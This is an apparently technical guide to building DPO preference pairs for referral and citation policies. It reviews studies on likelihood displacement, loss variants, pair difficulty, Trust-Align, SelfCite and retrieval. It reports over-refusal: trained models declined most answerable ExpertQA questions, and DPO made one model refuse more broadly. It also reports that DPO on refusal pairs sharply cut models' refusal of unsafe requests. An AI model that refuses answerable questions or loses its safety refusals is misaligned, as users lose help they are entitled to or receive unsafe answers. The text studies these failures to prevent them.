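Direct preference optimisation trains a model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so any consistent difference between the two can affect what it learns. Suppose a rejected answer says that ibuprofen is generally safe to take with anticoagulants if the patient follows the dosage on the packet and takes each tablet with food. This is false, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding even at the recommended dose. If the preferred answer explains that risk, cites a source and refers the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, training can reinforce all three behaviours. If the rejected answers also tend to use more clinical language than the preferred ones, the model may learn to avoid that language too.

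Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on reversed pairs. To make them, they took training pairs in which neither response showed a feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to add it. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general reward-model test barely changed.

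The changes varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophantic answers less. It makes sense to measure whether a model has a preference before building pairs to remove it.

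### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the worked ibuprofen example, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. If they were −4 and −9 instead, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the chosen response would be only about 1/55 as probable as under the reference model.

A log-ratio of −4 may be less serious than it sounds. In a 70-token response, it makes each token about 6% less probable on average. Whether the drop matters depends on where the lost probability has gone. It may have gone to another wording of the same advice, in which case nothing is lost.

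Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement". They studied it by using DPO to train models on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

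A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of two vectors, one summarising the text so far and one representing that token. A DPO step moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out.

In a made-up example, each word has two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how common it is as an answer. Subtracting "Never" (3, −1) from "No" (3, 1) leaves (0, 2), so the negation cancels out.

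| Word | Negative | Common | Change in score | Starting probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| Never | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.05 | −4.5 |
| Yes | −3 | 2 | +4 | 0.35 | +1.5 |

Each word's score changes by the inner product of its vector with (0, 2). The last column subtracts the probability-weighted average change, which is 2.5 here. "No" has gained relative to "Never", which is the intended effect of the preference pair, but it has become less likely because "Yes" gained more. This simplified example ignores that training also changes the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues' full analysis gives the same explanation.

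Their larger experiment used a policy much like a referral policy, training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model, and a judge labelled each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a general reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Those figures are for the training prompts, and the rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

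A developer who wants to teach a model to refer people to experts could easily collect pairs that teach something else. If the model already sends most people with risky questions to a pharmacist, two sampled responses will usually both contain a referral, and a judge will pick the better-written one. The label is correct, but it teaches the model about writing quality rather than when to refer.

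### Which pairs carry the risk

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause the chosen response to fall. Let h₊ be the sum of the model's summary vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and h₋ the same for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_+, h_- \rangle - \lVert h_+ \rVert^2$$

The score is zero for two identical responses and far below zero for two responses that the model represents very differently. A higher score means greater risk. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

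To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drops in likelihood.

That last result matters for the single-fault pairs recommended earlier. In the no-referral pair, for example, training has to create the whole gap between the two responses in their last sentence. If the model represents "It's best to ask your pharmacist" and "It's best to keep the leaflet" in much the same way, the "No" and "Never" problem could recur. Similar wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, though. Among Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs, those with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than those with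 one of each. A single-fault pair has one response that follows the policy and one that breaks it, which should help. However, nobody in these studies trained on single-fault pairs for a domain policy.

Reversed pairs, in which a short chosen response is preferred to a long rejected one, may carry more risk of displacement than ordinary pairs. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between summary vectors in the two responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. Pairs with high scores often had the longer response on the rejected side. A developer still needs some reversed pairs to break the link with length, but building the whole dataset from them would be unwise.

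When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding 85% of a dataset that experts wrote by hand would waste most of their work. For a domain policy, a less wasteful first step is to remove pairs in which both responses follow the policy or both break it. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

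### Changing the loss instead

Other researchers keep the pairs and add a term to the loss to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. The simplest is an SFT term, which is α times the negative log-probability of the chosen response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term stopped the probability from falling, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* why α is hard to set. The upward push on the chosen response is beta times the pair's weight, plus α. With beta at 0.1 and α at 1, which they describe as common settings, the SFT term supplies at least ten times as much of the push as DPO does. Its share grows during training because the pair's weight shrinks and α doesn't. In their test on a small model, this combination drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and took the model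 far from the reference model. With α at 0.1 or below, their analysis shows much the same problem as ordinary DPO.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model. The penalty subtracts λ times beta times the size of the chosen response's negative log-ratio from the margin, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

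Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can gain by making the rejected response less likely. In the loss, it replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of λ times its probability under the trained model plus (1 − λ) times its probability under the reference model. When λ is one half, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so the rejected response can contribute at most log 2, about 0.69, to the gap. Any further gain has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

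The two ibuprofen cases show how the losses differ. Beta is 0.1 throughout, and λ is 5 for DPO-Positive, a value chosen for illustration, and 0.5 for Bounded-DPO:

| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −4 and −9 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.474 | 1.701 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.570 | 0.872 |

All three losses start at 0.693, and under Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive the second case has a higher loss than that. Cho and colleagues prove that if the Bounded-DPO loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) times its reference probability. The proof covers a single pair, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset in which one pair's update can lower the probability of another's chosen response.

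They compared the methods on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as word limits, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but it led the next best method by about a point or less, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. DPO-Positive failed to raise the probability of some chosen responses in a toy problem with four prompts, but in their language-model test it raised the probability of the chosen responses and stayed close to the reference model, which weakens their case against it. These results justify trying either loss if the chosen responses are becoming less likely, but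 they don't show that a different loss can make pairs useful when both responses contain a referral.

### Whether difficult pairs do harm

Researchers disagree about whether to drop pairs that are harder to learn from. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of difficulty.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of preference pairs by the DPO loss on unseen pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half, computed the loss on each pair in the other half, and averaged over three splits. A pair has a high loss when the model can't predict its label from the rest of the data. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't stop the decline, which suggests that bad labels weren't the cause. Larger models could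 train on more of the difficult pairs before performance fell. The best share of the data to keep, counting from the easiest pair, was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

Pang and colleagues use "margin" for the gap between a judge model's ratings of the two responses, not for a difference in log-ratios. They count a pair with a small gap as difficult. They trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs and found, like Gao and colleagues, that DPO worked worse as the pairs got harder. They then ran DPO on the easier pairs and, instead of dropping the hard ones, followed it with SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.37 to 14.42.

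The two papers agree that DPO does badly on hard pairs, and differ only over whether SFT can still make use of them. Pang and colleagues did improve on ordinary DPO, but the gain depended on the benchmark and the threshold. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same model scored 16.6, against 20.4 for ordinary DPO. When they moved the threshold so that about a quarter of the data went to SFT, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 6.48, below that of ordinary DPO. Simply dropping hard pairs isn't reliable either. When Pang and colleagues tested Gao's method on a Llama chat model, it scored 3.25, against 19.53 for ordinary DPO.

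Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) present a sharper conflict in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, where they recommend training only on the hard pairs. They use a model already trained with DPO to compute the margin on every pair, then keep the tenth with the smallest margins. They report that this beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

Gao's loss is high exactly when the margin is small or negative, so the two methods rank pairs by nearly the same quantity but keep pairs from opposite ends of the ranking. Gao and colleagues rank pairs with models trained on the same dataset, so a pair can count as hard because it contradicts the other pairs. Qi and colleagues typically use a separate model with its own training history, and pairs that are hard for that model may not be hard for the one being trained.

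Their theoretical argument, that a pair with a small margin gets a large weight and so a large update, is inconclusive. The weight depends on the model being trained, and every pair has the same weight at the first step. A large update also helps only if it goes in the right direction, and Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs show that it may not.

A filter for domain-policy pairs should compare how well the two responses follow the policy, rather than how helpful they are in general. A response that cites the leaflet and one that drops the citation might score 8 and 7.5 for general helpfulness, so a filter that requires a 2-point lead on that score would delete the pair, even though the first response is clearly better under the citation policy. The filter should hold back pairs whose policy scores are close, particularly when the pairs will train a small model.

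### Checks before and after training

Two counts will catch many of the problems in the data before training starts. The first is how often a crude rule identifies the chosen response, such as picking the longer one, the one with more list items, or the one that mentions a pharmacist. A rule unrelated to the policy should be right about half the time. If picking the longer response is right 80% of the time, the data needs reversed pairs, in which the shorter response is chosen. Picking the response that mentions a pharmacist should be right on the risky questions and wrong on the plain ones. The second count is the number of pairs in which both responses follow the policy or both break it, and the developer should remove most of these. Anyone with access to the model's internal vectors can also compute CHES scores and read through the highest-scoring pairs.

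Plotting the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately during training helps because the loss and the margin are the same whether the two values are +2 and −3 or −4 and −9. A falling chosen log-ratio is a reason to stop and sample from the model, but it doesn't prove failure, since the model may be wording the same referral differently.

After training, the developer should sample answers to both the training prompts and new ones. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, refusals collapsed on the training prompts themselves, so this simple test would have exposed the problem. With 200 risky questions, a referral rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a small change may be due to chance. The developer can test for confounds with held-out reversed pairs. If the trained model gives a higher log-ratio to the long, expert-sounding answer that breaks the policy than to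 the short answer that follows it, the model has probably learned style. The developer should also check answers to plain questions. If the model used to explain "anticoagulant" in 20 words and now takes 60, it has learned from the pairs to write at length.

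## Pairs that teach citation and grounding in sources

A citation policy is easier to check than a hedging or referral policy because anyone can open the source and read it. It is also easy to obey in form only. A model can learn to put "according to the leaflet" before every sentence, including sentences on subjects that the leaflet never mentions. Before making any pairs, a developer has to decide which of four demands the policy makes:

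1. The answer contains citations.
2. The cited sources exist.
3. Each source supports the claim that cites it.
4. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model says so instead of answering from memory.

A few lines of code can check the first two. If the model cites documents in its prompt by number, the code only has to find the number and confirm that it matches a document. A person or another model has to check the third by comparing the claim with the source. The fourth is a form of abstention. To learn it, a model needs examples in which the documents lack the answer. Abstaining because the model itself lacks the knowledge is a different skill, closer to hedging.

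### Citation precision and recall

Two measures cover the third demand. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose that the user has pasted in the blood thinner's leaflet and a web page about headaches, and the model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
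|---|---|---|
| You shouldn't take ibuprofen with this medicine. | Leaflet | Yes |
| The two together raise the risk of bleeding. | Leaflet and headache page | The leaflet does, the headache page doesn't |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. | Leaflet | No, it doesn't mention paracetamol |

Two of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 50%. Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 57%. The sentence about paracetamol may well be true, but neither measure tests whether a sentence is true.

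Judging each citation alone is too harsh when two sources support a claim only together. For example, the leaflet might call the medicine an anticoagulant while another page warns against taking ibuprofen with anticoagulants. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, therefore count a citation as wrong only if it doesn't support the claim alone and the claim's other citations support it without that citation. Taken literally, this rule would accept a lone irrelevant citation, because there are no other citations to support the claim. Their code is evidently stricter, since they report identical precision and recall of about 8% for one baseline that attaches a single citation to each sentence.

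Both measures also exclude questions that a model declines to answer. A model that answers one question in a hundred and cites its sources perfectly scores 100%, so citation scores mean little without the share of questions answered.

### Verified quotes before DPO

Developers were training models to cite before DPO existed. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page or a document the user supplies. Human raters saw pairs of answers, marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it, and chose the one they preferred. Menick and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that passed both tests, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning.

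While the model writes a quote, the software allows only text that occurs in the source, so the model doesn't need training to avoid inventing quotes. Training only has to teach it to choose quotes that support the answer, which software can't enforce in this way.

Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from models, it could find real quotes that supported false claims.

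### Trust-Align: pairs built from a model's own mistakes

Song and colleagues applied DPO to the third and fourth demands in a method called Trust-Align. They work with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. They want every claim to come from those documents, even when the model could answer without them.

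Song and colleagues started with about 10,000 questions from three public datasets that include reference answers. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and ELI5 has posts from a Reddit forum asking for simple explanations. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together covered as much of the reference answer as the full hundred did. They then mixed relevant and irrelevant documents in different proportions to produce about 70,000 combinations of a question and its documents. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the relevant ones but supported none of the correct claims.

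If the documents contain an answer, the method builds the chosen response from only the correct claims that the documents support. GPT-4 joins these claims into a natural reply and labels each one. Software then looks for the smallest set of documents that covers each sentence's claims and replaces the labels with citations to those documents. If the documents contain no answer, the chosen response is a stock one-sentence apology for not finding an answer in the search results.

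For the rejected responses, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the source datasets and ran it on all 70,000 combinations. The model had learned to write in the style of the chosen responses, which should limit the differences in style that can confuse DPO. It made at least one error in 40,985 cases. They call all of these errors hallucinations, including needless refusals:

| Error | Cases | Weight | Severity |
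|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an answerable question | 8,786 | 0.50 | 1 if it happens |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 0.50 | 1 if it happens |
| Adds redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 | 1 minus citation precision |
| Cites sources that don't support the claim | 9,592 | 0.26 | 1 minus citation recall |
| Misses or misstates the correct claims | 14,783 | 0.40 | 1 minus the answer's F1 score |

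The last three weights match each error's share of the total for those three rows. A response's score is the sum of its severities, each multiplied by its weight. If the three-sentence ibuprofen answer contained every correct claim, it would score 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.33, or about 0.26. A reply to an unanswerable question scores 0.50. Song and colleagues ranked responses to answerable and unanswerable questions separately, kept the worst half, and got 19,000 pairs.

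The ranking favours gross failures over subtle ones. An answer whose claims are all correct can't score above 0.60, however bad its citations are, so a good answer with one misplaced citation will seldom be selected. The ranking also does little to sort replies to unanswerable questions. The published counts suggest that these replies don't count towards the other errors, in which case they all score 0.50 and the choice of the worst half is arbitrary.

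### What Trust-Align gained

Song and colleagues trained nine models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Their overall measure, Trust-Score, is the average of three F1 scores: one for answering or declining at the right times, one for giving the correct claims that the documents contain, and one for citations. The main comparison is with FRONT, an earlier method that trains a model to find supporting quotes first and then write the answer from them. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, along with those of SFT on the chosen responses alone:

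| Test set | Trust-Score: FRONT | SFT | DPO | Citation F1: FRONT | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| QAMPARI | 18.9 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| ELI5 | 27.2 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

Much of the large improvement over FRONT came from refusing unanswerable questions. FRONT answered nearly every question, although about 70% of those in QAMPARI and 79% of those in ELI5 were unanswerable. SFT on the chosen responses produced most of the improvement in Trust-Score. DPO helped most clearly with citations, where it beat SFT in 25 of 27 combinations of model and test set. This is probably because a wrong citation is a small flaw in an otherwise good answer, and SFT never shows the model examples of such flaws labelled as mistakes.

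DPO improved abstention less. Llama-2-7B declined 37% of ASQA's unanswerable questions after SFT and still only 55% after DPO, while the share of answerable questions that it answered fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the change was therefore a general shift towards refusing.

Prompting was a poor substitute for training in these small models. The untrained Llama-3-8B answered 90% of ASQA questions when its prompt included two worked examples, but only 1.5% when Song and colleagues added an instruction to refuse if the documents lacked the answer. Prompting worked better in larger models, and GPT-4 with the same instruction scored 69.7 on ASQA, slightly above the trained Llama.

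Each ablation removed one ingredient to see what it contributed, and removing all the unanswerable questions from the training data had the biggest effect. Llama-3-8B then answered every question in ASQA, and its Trust-Score fell from 69.2 to 59.0 and its citation F1 from 88.3 to 81.4. Without those questions, training didn't teach the model to meet the fourth demand.

Song and colleagues also removed the pairs for answer errors, citation errors and refusal errors, one kind at a time. On ASQA, each removal lowered Llama-2-7B's Trust-Score by 1.3 to 1.5 points. Removing the citation-error pairs lowered citation F1 by 2.4 points, but removing the answer-error pairs lowered it by 2.7 and removing the refusal-error pairs by 2.1. The variety of pairs seems to help, but it isn't clear from these results that each kind of pair teaches its own rule. More data didn't always help, since Llama-3-8B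 scored higher on QAMPARI and ELI5 when trained on the worst quarter of the responses than on the worst half.

### Outside the training datasets

Song and colleagues also tested the models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,169 questions that require specialist knowledge and were not used in training. All nine trained models beat FRONT on Trust-Score, and Llama-3-8B scored 54.9, about the same as GPT-4's 54.7.

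Those scores don't show how often the models declined questions that they could have answered. The documents contained an answer to 31% of the questions, but eight of the nine models answered fewer than that. Llama-3-8B answered 16%, so it must have declined at least 48% of the answerable questions. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7%, so it declined at least three-quarters of them. On ASQA, where 64% of the questions were answerable, the same model had answered 78%. It answered too many questions on ASQA and far too few here, which suggests that it hadn't learned to tell reliably whether the documents contain the answer.

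The citations held up better, but three of the nine models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had a lower citation F1 than FRONT. The format was the same as in training, with five documents, citations in the text and a stock refusal, so ExpertQA tests new questions and subjects but not a new kind of task. Song and colleagues report one score for the whole set, not one for each field, so a hospital couldn't tell how the models would do on medical questions.

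### SelfCite: scoring a citation by removing it

Trust-Align needs reference answers, and few hospitals or law firms have thousands of questions with verified claims. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) later removed this need by having the model score its own citations, based on how the cited text affects the probability of the sentence that cites it.

A good citation should pass two tests. If the cited text is necessary, removing it from the documents should make the model less likely to write the sentence. If it is sufficient, keeping only that text should leave the sentence about as likely as before. Let r be the sentence, C all the supplied text, and E the cited part. The two scores are

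$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r|C) - \log p(r|C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r|E) - \log p(r|C)$$

where C \ E is the supplied text without the cited part. Adding the two cancels log p(r|C) and leaves

$$\text{score} = \log p(r|E) - \log p(r|C \setminus E)$$

Suppose that the model writes "The two together raise the risk of bleeding" with a log-probability of −10 when it can see the whole leaflet. With made-up numbers, three possible citations might score as follows:

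| Cited text | Log-probability with only this text | Log-probability without this text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about ibuprofen | −11 | −25 | +14 |
| The sentence about storage | −27 | −10 | −17 |
| The whole leaflet | −10 | −27 | +17 |

The score easily separates the right sentence from the wrong one, but it is highest for the whole leaflet, since no part can be more sufficient than the full text. Chuang and colleagues therefore discard candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, unless the tokens all come from a single sentence.

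To make a pair, the model answers a question with citations, then samples ten alternative sets of citations for each sentence. On average, fewer than five of the ten are distinct. The method keeps the highest-scoring set for each sentence. The answer with the improved citations becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one. Both contain the same sentences, so the model can't learn a preference for tone or content from the pair.

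Length could still be a confound, because the improved citations tend to be slightly longer. When the original citation was shorter, Chuang and colleagues padded it with random nearby sentences from the document. The model then has to learn where to cite, not just to cite more.

They trained on pairs from 2,000 questions with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and so leaves more memory for long documents. The results should be relevant to DPO too, because Song and colleagues tried both losses on the Trust-Align pairs and DPO scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher on ASQA.

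The table shows average citation F1, judged by GPT-4o, over five sets of questions about long documents. LongCite-8B had already been trained to cite using annotated examples. The Llama model learned from citations that ContextCite, an automatic tool, had found by repeatedly deleting parts of the text, so its training used no human annotations.

| Method | LongCite-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
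| Before SelfCite | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| Picking the best citation for each answer, no further training | 77.5 | 67.3 |
| Training on the pairs | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| Training, then picking the best citation | 79.1 | 71.5 |

Training therefore did slightly better than searching for the best citation every time, and it avoids the computation the search requires. The trained LongCite model's citations were about 27% longer than before, despite the padding. Precision still rose on all five sets, so the model wasn't just citing more text to increase the chance of including the right sentence.

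The pairs can't teach a model to drop an unsupported claim, because the claim appears in both responses. If no sentence in the leaflet mentions paracetamol, SelfCite can only choose the least bad citation. The score also depends on the model's earlier training. If the training data already warned against taking ibuprofen with blood thinners, removing the leaflet's warning may barely change the probability of the sentence, and the correct citation will seem unnecessary.

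### Which claims people want cited

None of these methods covers which claims need a citation. Citing the leaflet after every sentence would make the ibuprofen answer tedious to read, and a citation after "It's best to ask your pharmacist" wouldn't help the reader.

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people to compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose which one should have a citation. The sentences came from eight categories, such as vague wording, doubtful claims and medical content, based on the labels that Wikipedia's editors attach to problem passages. When one sentence was medical, people chose it 57% to 76% of the time, depending on the other sentence's category.

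Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with people on 50 to 63% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of them too often picked sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed". People picked those sentences 59% of the time and Llama 70B picked them 75% of the time, perhaps because the label is common in its training data. All the models chose sentences with numbers or personal names less often than people did.

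Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on about 1,200 of the pairs. Agreement with people rose by 5.76% on average. This is a relative change, not a number of percentage points, and it varied a lot between models:

| Model | Relative change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +11.8% |
| Mistral Large | +9.7% |
| Llama 3B | +9.1% |
| Mistral Small | −0.2% |
| Llama 70B | −1.6% |

Llama 1B improved from about 50%, which is chance level, to about 56%. Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree, and 60% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

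The training and test pairs came from the same eight categories of Wikipedia sentences, so the test domains weren't new. Ando and Harada also didn't test deciding where to cite within an answer, which is a different task from choosing between two isolated sentences. Still, the medical result gives developers a reasonable default for building overuse pairs for citation, which is to put the needless citations on pleasantries and common knowledge, not on medical claims.

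### A real source that doesn't support the claim

A citation that names a real document but the wrong passage is harder to catch than an invented one. Matching words between the claim and the source isn't enough to show that the source supports the claim. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has. The correct answer is 38, and one retrieved document contains "38", but there it is the number of miles of the Appalachian Trail in a national park.

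They therefore used a second model, TRUE, which tests whether one text follows from another, to confirm each match. With word matching alone, 586 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions seemed answerable, but only 295 did after TRUE had checked the matches. A developer who relied on word matching would have labelled hundreds of unanswerable questions as answerable and trained a model to answer them.

Song and colleagues used TRUE both to build the training data and to score the citations, so a model could score higher by learning what TRUE accepts. A developer who does the same should have people check a sample.

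A pair can teach the rule directly by keeping the sentence and changing only the passage it cites. If the leaflet has numbered sections, the chosen response might cite the section on other medicines for the warning about ibuprofen, and the rejected response might cite the section on storage. SelfCite produces such pairs automatically. The citations in these pairs must point to specific passages, because a citation to the whole leaflet would be the same in both responses.

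### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Song and colleagues tested two versions of this approach with Llama-3-8B, which answered without seeing any documents. The first version then attached the most similar of five retrieved documents to each sentence, and the second used TRUE to find a supporting one. On ASQA, the first had a citation F1 score of 28.0 and the second 6.0, compared with 88.3 for the model trained with Trust-Align.

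The problem was that the model wrote the answer from memory, not that it wrote the answer before choosing citations. GopherCite also writes the claim before the quote, and SelfCite chooses citations for sentences that the model has already written, but in both the model has the documents in its context when it writes the claim. An answer written from memory may have no support in any of the five documents, and then no search of them can find a good citation.

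A citation can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't try to guarantee that a quote reflects why the model gave its answer. This hardly matters to a patient checking advice about ibuprofen, as long as the quote is genuine and relevant, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether the model used the leaflet at all. SelfCite comes closer to showing whether the model used a source, because its score measures how the cited text changes the probability of the sentence.

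### When the search misses the document

Better citations also depend on the search finding the right documents. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a question-answering system for 947 laws, standards and other documents on AI policy. They fine-tuned the retriever, the component that searches for passages, and separately trained Mistral-7B with DPO to write the answers. They then asked 300 questions based on expert commentary:

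| Retriever | Model writing the answers | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral | 0.581 |
| Original | Mistral | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuned | Mistral | 0.580 |
| Original | Mistral after DPO | 0.601 |
| Fine-tuned | Mistral after DPO | 0.559 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the retriever by some measures. On a scale where 1 means the first result is always relevant, the best version scored 0.75, up from 0.64. But accuracy didn't improve, and the system with both components fine-tuned did worst. With 300 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that neither change helped accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without web search.

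Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning improved the retriever's first result but not its top 20 as a whole. The model receives all 20 passages. The original retriever's top 20 contained 59% of the relevant passages, while those of the fine-tuned versions contained between 48% and 51%. The comparison somewhat favours the original, since the researchers labelled only passages that it had found. Even so, putting a good passage first doesn't necessarily help a model that reads all 20 if the retriever then misses other relevant passages.

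The DPO pairs weren't designed to teach grounding either, since the two answers in each pair were meant to differ in level of detail. Mistral answered each question twice, once with a prompt for a detailed analysis and once with a prompt for three to five sentences, and people picked the answer they preferred. Both prompts asked for citations and told the model to say if the context was insufficient. The share of claims that the context supported rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, as judged by Mistral itself.

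Mathur and colleagues also gave the model the document behind each question when they made the pairs. The training therefore had no cases where the document was missing, and the Trust-Align ablation suggests that such cases are essential. They were common in the real system. For example, the collection didn't include a 2026 US defence act, so a question about it retrieved the acts from earlier years, and the untrained model sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. The trained model didn't make that mistake, so DPO seems to have helped there. But when someone asked about South Korea's public sector and the search returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, the system described those countries' policies as South Korea's.

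Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident errors. They support this with examples rather than a count, so it isn't clear how often it happened. The examples do show which pairs were missing. The prompt should contain a near miss, such as last year's law or the leaflet for a similar medicine. The rejected response answers from it as if it were the right document, and the chosen one points out the mismatch:

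> The leaflet you pasted is for a different blood thinner, so I can't tell from it whether you can take ibuprofen with yours. Your pharmacist can check.

A matching pair should include the right leaflet in the prompt and use a refusal as the rejected response. Otherwise the model may learn to decline whenever someone pastes in a document, much as the Trust-Align models declined too often on ExpertQA. When a refusal is the right answer, it should tell the user what is missing. Trust-Align's stock apology is easy for software to detect, but it doesn't give the user this information.

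### When the source contradicts the model's memory

Models also answer from memory even when they are given documents. Song and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers to QAMPARI questions that appeared nowhere in the supplied documents. For Llama-3-8B, training cut this share from 15.6% to 4.4%, compared with 10.7% for GPT-4 and 27.8% for Claude 3.5. The trained models relied more on the documents, but they still made some correct claims that the documents didn't contain.

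These figures don't cover documents that contradict what the model remembers. Trust-Align's rule is to rely on the documents alone, which is sensible if they are accurate. GopherCite's performance on TruthfulQA shows the danger if they aren't. Suppose a user pastes in a forum page saying that ibuprofen is fine with blood thinners. Following this advice could cause a bleed, but an answer that repeats it and cites the page would have perfect citation precision and recall.

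The domain policy has to settle what the model should do here, because the pairs can't be labelled until it does. For medicine, a reasonable rule is to report what the source says and then state the disagreement:

> According to the page you pasted, the combination is fine, but taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can raise the risk of bleeding. I recommend checking with your pharmacist before you take any.

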